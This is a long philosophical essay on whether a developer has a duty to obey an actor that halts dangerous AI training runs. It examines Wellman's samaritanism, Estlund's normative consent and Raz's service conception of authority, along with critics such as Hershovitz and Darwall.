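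Her evidence is mixed. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, Japan's neighborhood associations, which until then had only done things like sweep streets and look after the elderly, came to clear the rubble. But nobody had to force an unwilling minority to take part, and a city can recover from mistakes in a way that an extinct species cannot. Her argument for deliberating in advance suits AI better than it suits earthquakes. Large training runs take months to prepare and carry out, which leaves time to decide what evidence should trigger a stop, who can appeal and when an order expires. Such rules would reduce the risk of abuse, but whoever halts the work would still lack the director's consent.

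### Honoring autonomy and promoting it

Extinction would end all autonomy, so an actor seeking to halt AI development may argue that anyone who values autonomy ought to welcome a halt. This argument treats autonomy as something to promote, so that there is as much of it as possible. Nozick wanted people to honor it, which means respecting the choices of each person they deal with even when interference would produce more autonomy overall. Honoring autonomy rules out fabricating evidence against a careful laboratory to frighten the public into supporting a halt, while promoting autonomy might permit it.

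Honoring people's autonomy and promoting autonomy in the world usually support the same action, though honoring it seems perverse if that means letting everyone die. Essential Scholars (2022) explains that Nozick based people's inviolability on their capacity to shape their lives according to a plan, and nobody would have plans after an extinction. But a director who starts a lethal training run fails to honor autonomy, because she kills 8 billion people who never agreed to the risk. Stopping her therefore doesn't require a theory about how much autonomy the world should contain.

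The attitudes lead to different conclusions when whoever imposes the halt has to act against people who endanger nobody, such as the cleaners who would die in an attack on a cluster. They also lead to different conclusions about the safe run. Stopping it saves no one and takes a decision away from the director, so someone promoting autonomy would have no reason to stop it if they knew it was safe. They have to argue instead for the policy of stopping every large run.

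Wolff's moral autonomy doesn't fit either side of this argument very well. It is a duty to take responsibility for one's own acts, which people neglect if they obey in order to survive but not if they die in a catastrophe. Wolff could agree that extinction would be terrible and still deny that it gives the director an autonomy-based reason to obey. A reason to obey would have to come from another duty, such as the duty not to let people die.

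If violating rights is bad, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one violation when it would prevent many. Raz's work may help to solve this puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that deontologists need something like his protected reasons, so that the rule against torture both counts against torturing and excludes the benefits of torturing from consideration. A threshold would then be the point at which those benefits count again. If catastrophe can lift the exclusion for torture, it should also lift the exclusion that comes with an order. A director who knew that obeying the halting actor would cause a disaster could then disobey, even if the order normally bound her.

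### What the halting actor gains

Alexander's claim that a forbidden act becomes permissible or mandatory is about the person who would commit it. Past the threshold, the halting actor may stop the director's run, or may even have a duty to stop it, but this does not yet establish what the director must do. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, points out that on Walzer's own argument, leaders who use the exemption violate their victims' rights. Even someone who thinks Britain was right to bomb German cities would not say that the residents had a duty to stay home and be bombed.

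The director's right not to be ruled also differs from her right to her cluster. Her right to the cluster forbids other people to interfere with it, and a catastrophe can override that right by making interference permissible. To override her right not to be ruled, a catastrophe would have to give the halting actor a new power to create duties for her by command. Similarly, if a stranger takes your boat without asking during a flood to save a family from a roof, the emergency permits him to use the boat but doesn't make him its owner, so he can't sell it afterwards.

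Defenders of a duty to obey can reply that thresholds limit the director's freedom as well as her protection. People may normally work on whatever they like, even if they could do more good elsewhere. According to the Encyclopedia's entry on deontology, it is equally plausible that these personal prerogatives give way when the consequences are awful enough. So if stopping her run would help to prevent extinction, she can't justify continuing by saying that she would rather train models. This reply seems right, and the duty it supports covers many more cases than the duty not to kill people. But she owes this duty to the people in danger, and it doesn't cover the safe run.

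A permission without a duty might also leave both sides free to fight. Nozick wondered whether an innocent person may fight back against someone who is justified in using force against him, but left the problem unsolved. If the director may defend her cluster and the halting actor may seize it, neither is morally required to give way, even with everyone's life at stake. A duty to obey would solve this problem, but so would Edmundson's smaller duty not to interfere with enforcement.

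A better argument for obedience is that it has good effects as a general practice. Developers who feel certain that their runs are safe will sometimes be wrong, so fewer people will die if all developers treat the order as binding. If consequences determine what is right once the threshold has been crossed, they may therefore support a duty to obey. The usual objection is that it makes no sense to follow a rule when breaking it would have better results, and the safe run is stipulated to be such a case. Defenders can answer that real developers never have grounds as good as the director's. That may be true, and it would give every real developer a strong reason to comply, but the reason would be just as strong if the limit were only advice.

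The actor imposing the halt needs an argument that its role makes disobeying it wrong in itself. Some philosophers have looked for such an argument in rescue cases, where one person takes charge and the others can save lives only by following that person's instructions.

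## 1996 to 2008: Whether an emergency creates a duty to obey without consent

Suppose Amy has a seizure and will die unless someone gets her to a hospital. The only car her companion Beth can find belongs to Cathy, who is away. Most people think Beth may take the car without asking. The American philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman thinks states may coerce people for the same reason. He introduced the argument in a 1996 article and developed it in *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, his half of the 2005 book *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* Simmons wrote the other half and defends the opposite answer.

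Wellman agrees with consent theorists that a state may not coerce people merely because coercion is good for them. But Beth takes the car for Amy's sake, not Cathy's, so it doesn't matter whether Cathy wants the benefit. In the same way, Wellman argues, a state may coerce each person in order to rescue everyone else from the dangers of life without a state. He thinks that without a state even well-meaning people would fight over property, because nobody could settle the rules. Like Locke, he expects victims to punish wrongdoers badly, and he adds that the people they punished would retaliate.

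His defense of the state depends on three factual claims. States provide vital benefits, people could not get these benefits without states, and states can provide them without unreasonably burdening the people they coerce. The halting actor would have to show the same about its order. Beth may not take Cathy's car if a taxi could get Amy to the hospital in time, and likewise the halting actor may not ban large training runs if inspections could make them safe. The burden must also be reasonable, so Beth may not cut off Cathy's arm even to save Amy's life. Bombing a cluster with the cleaners inside is worse than that, though switching the cluster off is more like taking the car.

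If the halt meets these conditions, the halting actor is probably permitted to stop the safe run too, but this is still only a permission to stop. Similarly, Beth may take the car if she has good reason to think Amy is dying, even if Amy turns out only to have fainted.

### A fair share of the rescue

In *Doing One's Fair Share*, the next chapter of the book, Wellman acknowledges that he has not yet answered the philosophical anarchist, because he has discussed only whether states may coerce people, not what those people owe. He then argues that danger creates duties as well as permissions. On his view, just as Cathy would have a duty to lend her car if she were there, citizens have a duty to help rescue one another from lawlessness by obeying the law.

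This step is harder to defend. Cathy's duty is to help Amy, and she would have it even if she found Amy alone. Beth might tell her that Amy needs the car, but Beth's telling her would not create the duty. A state also survives if one person disobeys it, so rescuing everyone else doesn't require any particular citizen's obedience.

Wellman appeals to fairness to deal with the second difficulty. The rescue is a joint chore, and each person owes a share of it. A citizen may not withhold her taxes and send the money to famine relief, even if it would do more good there, because she can enjoy that freedom only if most other people go without it. By the same reasoning, a developer may not ignore the halt and give $10 million to safety research instead.

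Wellman's argument covers a developer whom Simmons's discussion of fair play left out, one who thinks the danger is imaginary. She never accepted the benefits of a halt, but on Wellman's account she still owes her share, because she owes it for the sake of other people.

The fairness argument is harder to apply to a safe run. The tax rebel needs other people to keep paying, because the state would collapse if everyone refused. But if every developer did only runs that were safe and that it had excellent grounds for thinking safe, nobody would be in danger. So the director can allow everyone else the exception she wants for herself. Fairness gives her a reason to stop only if she claims more than that, such as a right to go ahead whenever she feels confident.

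Wellman considers a similar worry about ordinary laws in a later chapter, *Just and Unjust Laws*. He limits the duty to the just laws of a legitimate regime and discusses the objection that samaritanism cannot justify state functions that demand very large sacrifices or rescue nobody. Stopping the safe run rescues nobody and might require a large sacrifice from the laboratory.

Simmons replies in his half of the book that duties of rescue are occasional and limited. They arise when someone is in danger and others are in a position to help, and they end when the danger does, whereas states demand lifelong obedience on thousands of matters. Cathy might have to lend her car this afternoon without having to drive Beth around from then on. Simmons also objects that duties of rescue do not determine whom anyone must obey, which is the problem of particularity he had raised against other theories.

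The objection that a rescue takes an afternoon while obedience lasts a lifetime is weaker against a halt than against a state, because a halt order covers one subject and one danger. It still has some force, since a halt could last for decades. People do not usually think a duty to rescue requires someone to reorganize her working life indefinitely, although a developer's duty not to endanger others has no such time limit. The objection about whom to obey is more serious. Wellman answers that lawlessness can end only if everyone in a territory follows the same rules. Applied to a halt, his answer shows that somebody has to set a limit, but not that the halting actor has the right to set it.

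Lefkowitz (2007), in *Simmons' Critique of Natural Duty Approaches to the Duty to Obey the Law*, finds Wellman's theory defective but thinks several of Simmons's objections fail. *Samaritanism and Political Obligation* argues that the theory cannot even require people to support the central functions of the state. A state founded on rescue also ought to help whoever is in the worst trouble, wherever they live, which conflicts with most people's expectation that a state will put its own poor first. A halt avoids this problem because it protects everyone. But famine and disease also endanger people, so if rescuing strangers entitles the halting actor to shut down a laboratory, it may also entitle that actor to make the laboratory's owners pay for malaria treatment, which goes further than most supporters of a halt intend.

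### Joe and the flight attendant

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the philosopher David Estlund (2005) tried to derive a duty to obey in an emergency from consent. In his example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a plane crash shouts at a passenger, "You! I need you to do as I say!" The passenger, Joe, refuses. Estlund points out that consent theorists must say Joe's refusal frees him from any duty to follow her instructions, even if he has other duties to the injured. As Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable." Estlund finds this implausible. He argues that because Joe was wrong to refuse, his refusal is void, and the flight attendant has the authority she would have had if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

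He supports the idea by pointing to an asymmetry in consent theory. Most consent theorists hold that some acts of consent, such as agreeing to become a slave, are void for moral reasons even if they express what the person wants. Yet they treat every refusal as effective, including the most callous. A consent theorist could restore the symmetry by holding that consent is void only when it fails to express the person's will, but she would then have to accept voluntary slavery.

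Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, sets out the argument in nine steps, which come to roughly this:

1. If a person consented to an authority, she would be under it.
2. If her refusal is void, she is in the position she would have been in if she had consented.
3. Her refusal is void if it is wrong.
4. So if she wrongly refuses an authority, she is under it anyway.
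5. If nobody asked her, her silence protects her only if a refusal would have done so.
6. So she is under any authority that it would have been wrong for her to refuse.

The fifth step matters to the halting actor, which never asked the director for her consent. Estlund argues that asking would have given her only a trivial choice, because a refusal would have had no effect. Most of the dispute is about the third step.

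Estlund's theory is a version of hypothetical consent, the idea that people can be bound by what they *would* have agreed to. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, quotes Ronald Dworkin's objection to this idea, the best-known one, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all." Someone may have had good reasons to agree to a rule, and those reasons may justify applying it to her, but her imaginary agreement adds nothing to them. Stark thinks the objection doesn't apply to theories of morality in general, since hardly anyone supposes that the duty not to hurt people depends on consent. Stark also thinks political theories can survive the objection if legitimacy and obligation are understood in a certain way.

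Estlund claims only that Joe's refusal lacks its usual power to block authority, not that Joe's imaginary agreement is a weak sort of promise. The obvious objection is that the injured passengers' need must then create the authority directly, which makes consent unnecessary. Estlund answers that a person who ought to accept a new authority is not necessarily under it already. If a driver asks her passenger to follow her reasonable requests about looking after the car, it might be wrong of him to refuse even though she has no authority over him yet.

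The detour matters because a duty to help lasts only as long as one's help is useful, whereas a promise can bind someone even after the promised act turns out to be useless. If it would be wrong for the director to refuse to commit herself to a halt, she may be bound even when stopping helps nobody, which Wellman's argument could not easily show.

### The bandages and the water

Estlund tests his example with a mistaken order. The flight attendant tells Joe to fetch the bandages, but Joe believes, correctly, that it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages because the flight attendant is in charge, unless the stakes are especially high. If Joe had a duty to follow her only when she was right, she would be his leader but have no authority over him.

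Joe is in nearly the same position as the director. He knows his order is mistaken, and Estlund says he should obey it. But in his case disobeying still has bad effects. The flight attendant may wait for bandages that don't come, or stop treating someone to argue. Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship would fetch the bandages to avoid these effects, without thinking he owed anyone obedience.

The example has to leave out those effects to match the safe run. Suppose Joe can pick up the water on his way, the bandages arrive in time and the flight attendant never finds out. It is hard to believe he has wronged her. If he hasn't, the original case seemed to involve authority only because disobedience would have disrupted the rescue. Estlund could reply that a small wrong remains, as it may when someone secretly breaks a promise and no one is harmed, but Joe made no promise.

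Maring (2022), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, rejects both samaritan and normative-consent accounts of authority. He describes a group facing a disaster too big for any one person to handle. Someone seizes control and gives orders, and the others are morally obligated to follow them because she is telling them to do the right things. He then applies Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should not assume more than it needs. If a flight attendant orders Joe to fetch bandages, and his duty to the injured already explains why he should, we need not add that she has a right to his obedience.

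### When a wrongful refusal still counts

In other parts of life, a refusal can be wrong and still be binding. Estlund describes a spouse who has promised to be sexually available to some degree and who refuses too often. He thinks the refusals might be wrong, but each still makes sexual contact impermissible. If someone has borrowed your car several times, it may be wrong of her not to lend you hers when she isn't using it, but you may not take it without her consent. However, if your roommate never lets you play the stereo, Estlund thinks you may at some point ignore his refusal and play it.

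He admits that he has no general rule for separating these cases. He suggests that if the spouse's or car owner's refusal were void, someone else could interfere with that person's body or property, whereas a void refusal of authority only places a duty on the person who refused. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, makes the same point about helping a friend clean his garage. If you owe him the favor and it would be wrong to refuse to work under his direction, you have a duty to do as he asks, but he may not force you.

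So normative consent would give the director a duty to stop but wouldn't entitle anyone to seize her cluster. The halting actor would need something like Wellman's argument about Cathy's car to justify the seizure.

Edmundson tests the idea with a transfer of property. A rich man wrongly refuses to give $5 to a destitute man who needs it for food. The destitute man might be justified in taking the money, but the rich man has not given it to him. Estlund replies that his theory concerns authority and does not imply that a wrongly refused gift counts as given.

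Contracts of employment are a harder test, because they put one person under another's direction. Suppose a surgeon wrongly refuses a job at a desperately understaffed hospital for a petty reason. It doesn't follow that she works there, or that she must turn up and obey the chief surgeon. Yet treating her refusal as void would not let anyone touch her or her property, so Estlund's suggestion implies that she is under the hospital's authority. He could say that the hospital's need is less urgent than a plane crash, but then the authority would come mostly from the urgency. Edmundson (2011) concludes more generally that substitutes for consent share too few of its virtues to support political obligation.

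### Who takes charge, and for how long

Several people may try to lead a rescue. In Edmundson's version of the crash, a man named George "Foghorn" Wilson starts shouting orders in a booming voice. The passengers ought to follow him because everyone can hear him, but neither Edmundson nor Estlund thinks he has authority. Estlund's reason is that the passengers no longer have to follow Foghorn once he sends them the wrong way. If they still had to, he would seem to have a kind of authority.

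Suppose that Foghorn, the flight attendant and a trauma surgeon are all shouting different instructions. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse all three, but not wrong to refuse Foghorn in order to follow the surgeon. Normative consent therefore gives one rescuer authority over Joe only if something else already singles her out, such as her training or the fact that the other passengers are following her. Estlund says that his theory is meant to explain authority where it exists, not to identify who has it. That is a fair defense, but the theory still gives the director no way to tell whether the halting actor is like the flight attendant or like Foghorn.

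A halt also differs from Joe's emergency because it may last for years, which gives developers time to examine its terms. Joe can't reasonably ask for an appeals procedure while people are bleeding. If the terms of a halt are bad, the director does nothing wrong by refusing, so her refusal is valid. And if she could rightly have held out for better terms, asking her would have given her a choice that mattered. Normative consent can therefore support only a halt whose terms it would be wrong to reject.

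Even a well-designed halt might not let developers exempt themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 directors will each someday be sure that a forbidden run is safe, and that 49 will be right. If each agrees to obey except when she is sure, one lethal run goes ahead. No director can know beforehand that she won't be the one who is mistaken, so it would be wrong for any of them to insist on that exception. By Estlund's argument, all 50 are bound as if they had promised to obey without the exception, including the 49 whose runs are safe. This is a better argument than Wellman's for stopping the safe runs.

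The argument is weaker if a director's evidence is good enough to convince other people. A halt that let independent reviewers approve such runs would save some of the 49 harmless models and, if the reviewers were reliable, would still block the lethal run. The director could rightly refuse a halt without such a review, but if she was offered one and went ahead without using it, her decision would be much harder to justify.

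Estlund defends the authority of juries in a similar way. He thinks people's commitment to a system of public justice is valuable in itself, so it would be wrong to refuse to commit to one. A jailer therefore has a duty, within limits, not to release a convicted prisoner who is innocent. The director of the safe run is like a jailer who knows that the verdict was mistaken. Estlund's argument depends on trials being much better than chance at finding the guilty, and a body that judges training runs would need a comparable record.

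The philosopher Henry Richardson asked whether people in a working democracy need to commit themselves when most comply anyway. Estlund answered that there is a "compliance gap" between how much people obey now and how much they would obey if they thought the law had authority. He cited an official estimate that tax evasion cost the United States $353 billion in 2001, and guessed that many people who break the law believe they are justified. A much smaller gap could defeat a halt, since a single lethal run might be enough. This makes the commitment more valuable, but it also gives the halting actor a reason to rely on something firmer than the developers' sense of duty.

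### Experts and bosses

Joe ought to accept the flight attendant's instructions partly because of her training, and an actor imposing a halt might hope that its scientists' knowledge would likewise help give people a duty to obey it. But Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy" of inferring that someone has a right to decide because they know what should be done. He asks such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

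Estlund pressed the point in a 2006 Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, he argued that even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and that this possibility is enough to keep economists' expertise from justifying authority over everyone. Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed, and explained in *On Bosses* that he thinks his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

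Estlund disregards objections to authority that depend on crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another, but he counts reasonable objections even when they are mistaken. For example, even if the pope knew God's will, atheists' doubts would still count against coercing them on the basis of Catholic doctrine. By this standard, even a halting actor that is right about AI needs a case for its authority that no reasonable developer could reject.

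Almost all reasonable passengers would accept that cabin crew know more than they do about evacuating a plane, but reasonable people disagree about who can tell a lethal training run from a harmless one. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political decisions often involve complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise isn't available. *Authority and Expertise* adds that even when citizens have reason to obey experts, they may have reason to obey different ones, in which case no single expert has authority over them all. One director might do best to trust a government's testers and another to trust a university's, but a halt needs both to keep to the same limit.

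Estlund himself thinks a democratic procedure can bind people even when it makes mistakes, provided it does better than chance and no undemocratic arrangement acceptable to every reasonable point of view would do better. A halt order from such a procedure might therefore bind the director in the safe run, if the procedure included her. An order from a company, or from a foreign government whose decisions she had no part in, would not bind her on this ground, however good its scientists were.

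This standard seems too demanding if a reasonable but mistaken doubter could use it to prevent anyone from stopping a lethal run. Estlund applies it to enforcement as well as to authority, so the halting actor could not justify force merely by pointing to its expertise. But to take Cathy's car, Beth needs good evidence that Amy is dying and that there is no other way to save her. She does not need to persuade every reasonable bystander that she is an expert first. The halting actor can defend stopping a dangerous run in the same way, without claiming that its knowledge gives it a right to be obeyed.

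## 2003 to 2010: Raz's second reply and what it concedes

Raz's first reply showed how it could be reasonable to follow someone else's directives, but many critics still asked why that should put one person under another's will. He returned to this question in "The Problem of Authority", twenty years after *The Morality of Freedom*. Raz admitted that many people had found his theory implausible, and that it might look too thin because it relied on very few ideas and had moved far from traditional ones. He modified parts of it and defended the rest.

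### What judgment is for

In the 1970s Raz had argued that a person who defers to someone else can still be acting on her own judgment. He now argued that people value the ability to judge for themselves mainly because it helps them do what they have reason to do, and that other methods help too. People make promises so that they can't easily change their minds, and they set alarm clocks because they don't trust themselves to wake up. Following an authority is another such method.

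This argument depends on a distinction between conforming to a reason, which means doing what it requires, and complying with it, which means doing so *for* that reason. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of Aaron, who visits his grandmother in the hospital only because he hopes to run into a woman he has a crush on. He conforms to his reason to visit without complying with it, and the visit doesn't show his grandmother the respect it should. Raz thought such cases were special and that most reasons require only conformity. The director's reason not to kill people seems to require only conformity, since the people who survive are just as safe if she stopped only because of an order.

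Wolff would reject Raz's starting point, because he thought people had a duty to decide for themselves even when doing so didn't improve their decisions. But he also required them to inform themselves first, which seems pointless unless the main purpose of deciding for oneself is to decide well. Raz explains that requirement better than Wolff did. Still, deciding well can't be all that matters. Someone who followed excellent instructions all her life, even about whom to marry, would have missed something, and Raz included the independence condition to allow for that.

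Raz's example of an accident shows that people may have authority even if nobody appointed them or agreed to obey them. Several people want to help the injured, but they will get in one another's way unless somebody coordinates them. Raz says that "we must yield" to whoever can do it. A helper who insisted on using her own judgment would defeat the purpose that makes her judgment valuable, which is to save the injured. Estlund's flight attendant is in a similar position, though Raz doesn't need the claim that a wrongful refusal is void.

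The example helps a halting actor without a treaty or office to point to. But the person who takes charge at an accident may know no more about medicine than the other helpers. They should follow her because somebody has to coordinate them, and that reason limits what she can tell them to do. She can send one helper to direct traffic and another to call an ambulance, but she can't order a driver a mile away to turn off his radio. The director with a safe run that nobody will ever discover is more like that driver, because she isn't in anyone's way.

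### Agreeing to obey

Consent theorists would say that the helpers have a duty to obey only if they have agreed to. Raz made two points in reply.

Raz first argues that agreeing to obey leaves a person as subject to another's will as before. Suppose the director signs an agreement to respect the halt, and a year later receives an order she thinks is mistaken. The halting actor's will now determines what she must do, just as it would if she had signed nothing. Her signature doesn't make that position any less degrading for a rational person, if it is degrading at all. And if it isn't, her signature can't have been needed to avoid degradation.

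This is a good argument against anyone who thinks obedience is an affront to reason unless the person consented to it. Wolff didn't think that, since he called even a free promise to obey a kind of slavery. Neither did Simmons, who objects to people imposing their authority on others, however gentle or rational it is. A patient under anesthetic is equally helpless whether or not she agreed to the operation, but without her agreement it is assault.

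Raz's second point is that consent is binding only when independent reasons make it so. Hershovitz, who criticizes Raz on other grounds, agrees on this point and compares consenting to a wicked government with promising to do something atrocious. Neither creates the obligation it would in better circumstances. Raz concluded that consent to a political authority is effective only if the authority also passes some other test of legitimacy.

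Consent theorists can accept that consent isn't sufficient for authority, as Raz has shown, because it may still be necessary. A promise to lend a neighbor your car binds you only if the loan is harmless and people have good reason to keep promises, but those facts don't oblige you to lend the car if you never promised to. To show that consent isn't necessary, Raz has to rely on cases like the accident, where people seem to have a duty to follow someone they never agreed to follow.

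According to Hershovitz, Raz still thought consent could strengthen an existing obligation and express trust in a government. He thought it could even create authority where deciding for oneself is an "optional good." For instance, someone who enjoys planning her holidays may still leave it to a friend, and her agreement puts the friend in charge. Raz didn't think the authority of a modern state was like this. Deciding for oneself whether to train a lethal model isn't an optional good, though a laboratory's choice between two harmless projects might be.

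### What the independence condition leaves open

Raz conceded that the independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself, only "frames the question." It identifies what people have to settle before they accept an authority, but not which matters meet the condition. Hershovitz mentions two choices that Raz left to individuals, career and friends, even if a government would choose better.

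A director who calls building large models her life's work can accept the condition, and so can a halting actor that puts survival first. Raz's concession favors neither of them, but it means that nobody can defend a halt by citing his theory alone. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) finds a similar reticence in Raz's earlier work. It defends him against Himma's charge that he set no substantive limits on what an authority may do, but says he set them "reluctantly and equivocally."

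Raz also conceded that some conflicts between acting rightly and deciding for oneself have no answer. Suppose a patient with an incurable disease would live twelve months on the treatment she would choose and fourteen on her doctor's choice. She may find no fact that settles whether two extra months are worth more than deciding for herself. The options needn't be equally good, because if they were, a third extra month would settle the matter, and it may not.

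This second concession helps the anarchist. The independence condition requires acting rightly to be *more* important than deciding for oneself. If neither is more important, the condition fails, so there is no authority on that matter and the decision is left to the individual.

It is hard to believe that preventing everyone's death involves one of these conflicts. But a halt that starts with obviously dangerous models might later extend to much smaller ones, where it would reduce an already tiny risk and shut down whole fields of research. At some point the comparison might have no answer, and the actor imposing the halt would lose its authority even if its orders still did a little good.

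In his second reply, Raz concedes that his first may have missed what is special about being subject to another person's will. He had treated authority as one of many ways to do better than by relying on one's own judgment, but some of the others don't involve obeying another person. If the director installed software that refused to start any run above a certain size, it would block the same runs as a halt order with the same limit. But the people who issue the order could also make an exception for her rivals, change the limit because they dislike her, or demand that she explain herself.

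Owens thinks Raz addressed the real question of why anyone should let somebody else decide for them, but overlooked a narrower question about obedience. This criticism helps consent theorists more than it helps Wolff. Wolff objected to giving up the final decision, which someone might do by relying on a machine. Consent theorists object to being ruled by a person who has no right to rule them, and showing that the person's directives are useful doesn't answer that objection.

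### Knowledge, power and force

Raz added the condition that an authority must be knowable to its subjects. An authority is supposed to help people act on their reasons, and it can't do this reliably if they have no good way to tell who has authority or what it requires. Someone who follows the right adviser by luck could just as easily have followed a bad one. The director must therefore be able to find out that the halting actor judges better than she does, though she doesn't have to know it already.

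Kirby asks whether Raz's theory also presupposes a stronger condition, that a person reliably *believes* the authority meets the other conditions. Suppose the halting actor publishes its full record and the director never reads it. She could have known that the actor was more reliable than she is, so the actor can pass Raz's knowability test. But she has no belief about this, so under the stronger condition she would escape the duty through laziness. That seems wrong when other people's lives are at risk, which is a reason to prefer Raz's weaker condition here.

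Even the weaker condition is hard for an actor imposing a halt to meet. Suppose its tests prove that models above the limit escape control, but publishing the tests would teach people how to build such models. If the actor keeps the tests secret, developers can't know that it is right, so on Raz's account it has no authority over them. It may still be permitted to stop their training runs. If it also wants authority, it could show the tests to reviewers whom the developers have good reason to trust.

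Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, compare a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you with a lifestyle coach you hired to collect it. Both give you the same life-changing instruction. Most people would deny that the stranger has authority over you, and Star and Delmas suggest that Raz can agree, because you have no well-grounded trust in him. But they doubt that anyone can state the condition precisely. They fear that mere knowability is too weak to create authority, while a stricter condition might turn authority into ordinary expertise. For example, if the director had to know enough to see why each order was correct, she would not need the orders.

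Another of Raz's conditions was that a political authority must be effective, meaning that people mostly do what it says. Star and Delmas quote his reason from 1986, that the case for political authorities depends largely on their ability to solve coordination problems and get people out of prisoner's dilemmas. A panel of scientists that everyone ignored could do neither, so it would have no political authority, however good its advice was.

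The condition favors whoever can impose a halt. It also gives Raz a partial answer to Simmons's question about which authority a person must obey. If two coalitions announce different limits and nearly every laboratory follows the first coalition's, the second coalition can't coordinate anyone. But the halting actor's authority then depends on the behavior of the people it claims to rule. If half the laboratories defied it successfully, it would be less able to end the race, and the other half would have less reason to treat its orders as binding.

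Effective power doesn't by itself include a right to use force. In 1985 Raz wrote that he might be justified in knocking out people with dangerous diseases and locking them up to protect the public, but that he would not be exercising authority over them. He added in 2006 that even a legitimate political authority needs a separate justification for using force. An actor who halts AI development therefore has to justify both its claim to obedience and its use of coercion. This concession suits consent theorists, who had already separated the two, but it also means that the actor could fail to justify its claim to obedience and still be right to cut the power.

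Many people want more from a government than useful directives and justified force. They want to see its actions as their own, as a team member who sat on the bench might still say "we won." Raz accepted this as an ideal, but he denied that a government must achieve it to be legitimate. Someone who feels like a stranger in her own country may still have a duty to follow its rules on radioactive waste. If he is right, the director can't reject a foreign halt order merely because it isn't the act of a community she belongs to. Hershovitz had argued three years earlier that taking part in government matters much more than Raz allows.

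### Deciding together

Raz asks when some people have a right to rule others. According to Hershovitz, in asking this Raz assumes that rulers and subjects are different people, whereas in an ideal democracy citizens bind themselves. A married couple can decide together where to live, and a football team can decide which tournament to enter, without anyone ruling anyone else.

The normal justification thesis, Raz's test of whether people act better by following directives, takes no account of how anyone arrived at them. Hershovitz thinks that is fine for doctors. If a doctor prescribes the right drug, her patient has no reason to care whether she found it by reading journals or by asking a colleague. But people care how governments make decisions, and they may object to a good law if officials made it in secret.

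Hershovitz gives several reasons for this difference. Governments affect so much of people's lives that someone with no say in government has less control over her own life. Moral and political experts are harder to identify than medical ones, so nobody has an obviously better claim to decide. People with no voice may also become resigned and alienated, even if they are governed well. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right." Satisfying Raz's test may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to be legitimate.

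Raz's defenders might say that if people have reason to decide together, obeying a democratic decision helps them act on that reason, so the normal justification thesis already covers democracy. Hershovitz replies that this would make the thesis empty, since it would then fit whichever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true. A drug regulator passes the thesis's test if people make better decisions about drugs by following it, however the regulator reaches its own decisions. Hershovitz's reply is convincing because Raz gave the value of deciding for oneself a separate condition, and he could have done the same for the value of deciding together.

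Raz partly agreed with Hershovitz. He had written that participation is valuable in itself and may justify "some shortfall" in how well a government performs, but also that democracy's legitimacy depends on delivering sound decisions. Hershovitz suspects that he himself would accept a larger shortfall than Raz. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority, and that Raz's theory doesn't even explain why they should be sounder than other decisions.

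Hershovitz's view could support a halt in cases where Raz's theory can't easily do so. If everyone affected took part in a fair decision to limit model size, the director might have a duty to respect the limit even when her run was safe, because the duty would come from the procedure. But a halting actor that consulted nobody would lack this kind of legitimacy even if it was right about every run.

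Two of the questions he leaves unanswered are especially difficult for a halt: how far the duty of people who lose a vote extends, and how someone becomes a member of the community making the decision. Suppose twenty countries hold a fair vote and order a worldwide halt. A director in one of those countries who voted against it is on the losing side, but a director in a twenty-first country isn't on either side because she had no vote.

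Hershovitz also concedes that a fair procedure that kept producing disasters might undermine the values that made people want it, and that democracy may sometimes be "a luxury too expensive to afford." For most policies, citizens can see the results of a bad decision and vote again. They couldn't do this after human extinction, so the case for deciding together is weakest when a single mistake would be fatal.

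### The financial adviser

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's theory lacks a different element, the standing to hold someone accountable. If a stranger steps on your foot, you can demand that he move, and he has to answer to you if he doesn't. Other people can also demand it as members of the moral community. According to *The Second Person Standpoint*, a review of Darwall's 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he extends this to all of morality, so that being under a moral obligation just is being accountable to someone.

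Darwall criticized Raz in three articles published between 2009 and 2011. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) quotes an example from the second, in which Darwall has good reasons to save for his retirement. He would do better if he followed a financial expert's directives, and he has no strong reason to make the decisions himself. Raz's normal justification thesis seems to imply that the expert has authority over him. But if he ignored her and bought the wrong fund, he would be foolish without having violated any right of hers.

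Star and Delmas discuss another of Darwall's examples, an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner might do well to treat the recording as a binding order, but the clock has no authority over him. Darwall thinks it would make no difference if the owner hired a person to stand by the bed and give the order.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) says that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind." A tennis player might play better if she believed she was going to win, but that isn't evidence that she will win. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't show that the person is one. Darwall agrees with Raz that an authority's directives replace some of a person's other reasons, but he thinks they do so only because the person is accountable to the authority.

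Raz had already replied to the example of the financial expert. Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the financial expert has no authority over Darwall, but denied that the normal justification thesis implies otherwise. As McBride reconstructs his argument, it has three steps:

1. The expert knows which fund Darwall should choose, and Darwall can know that she is an expert.
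2. When she tells him which fund it is, he should believe her, and then he knows it too.
3. She no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so he gains nothing further by treating her instruction as binding.

Raz concluded that the thesis isn't satisfied if the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it represents an expert's opinion. He thought the instructions that do create authority typically coordinate people or draw an exact line where people's reasons leave only a vague one.

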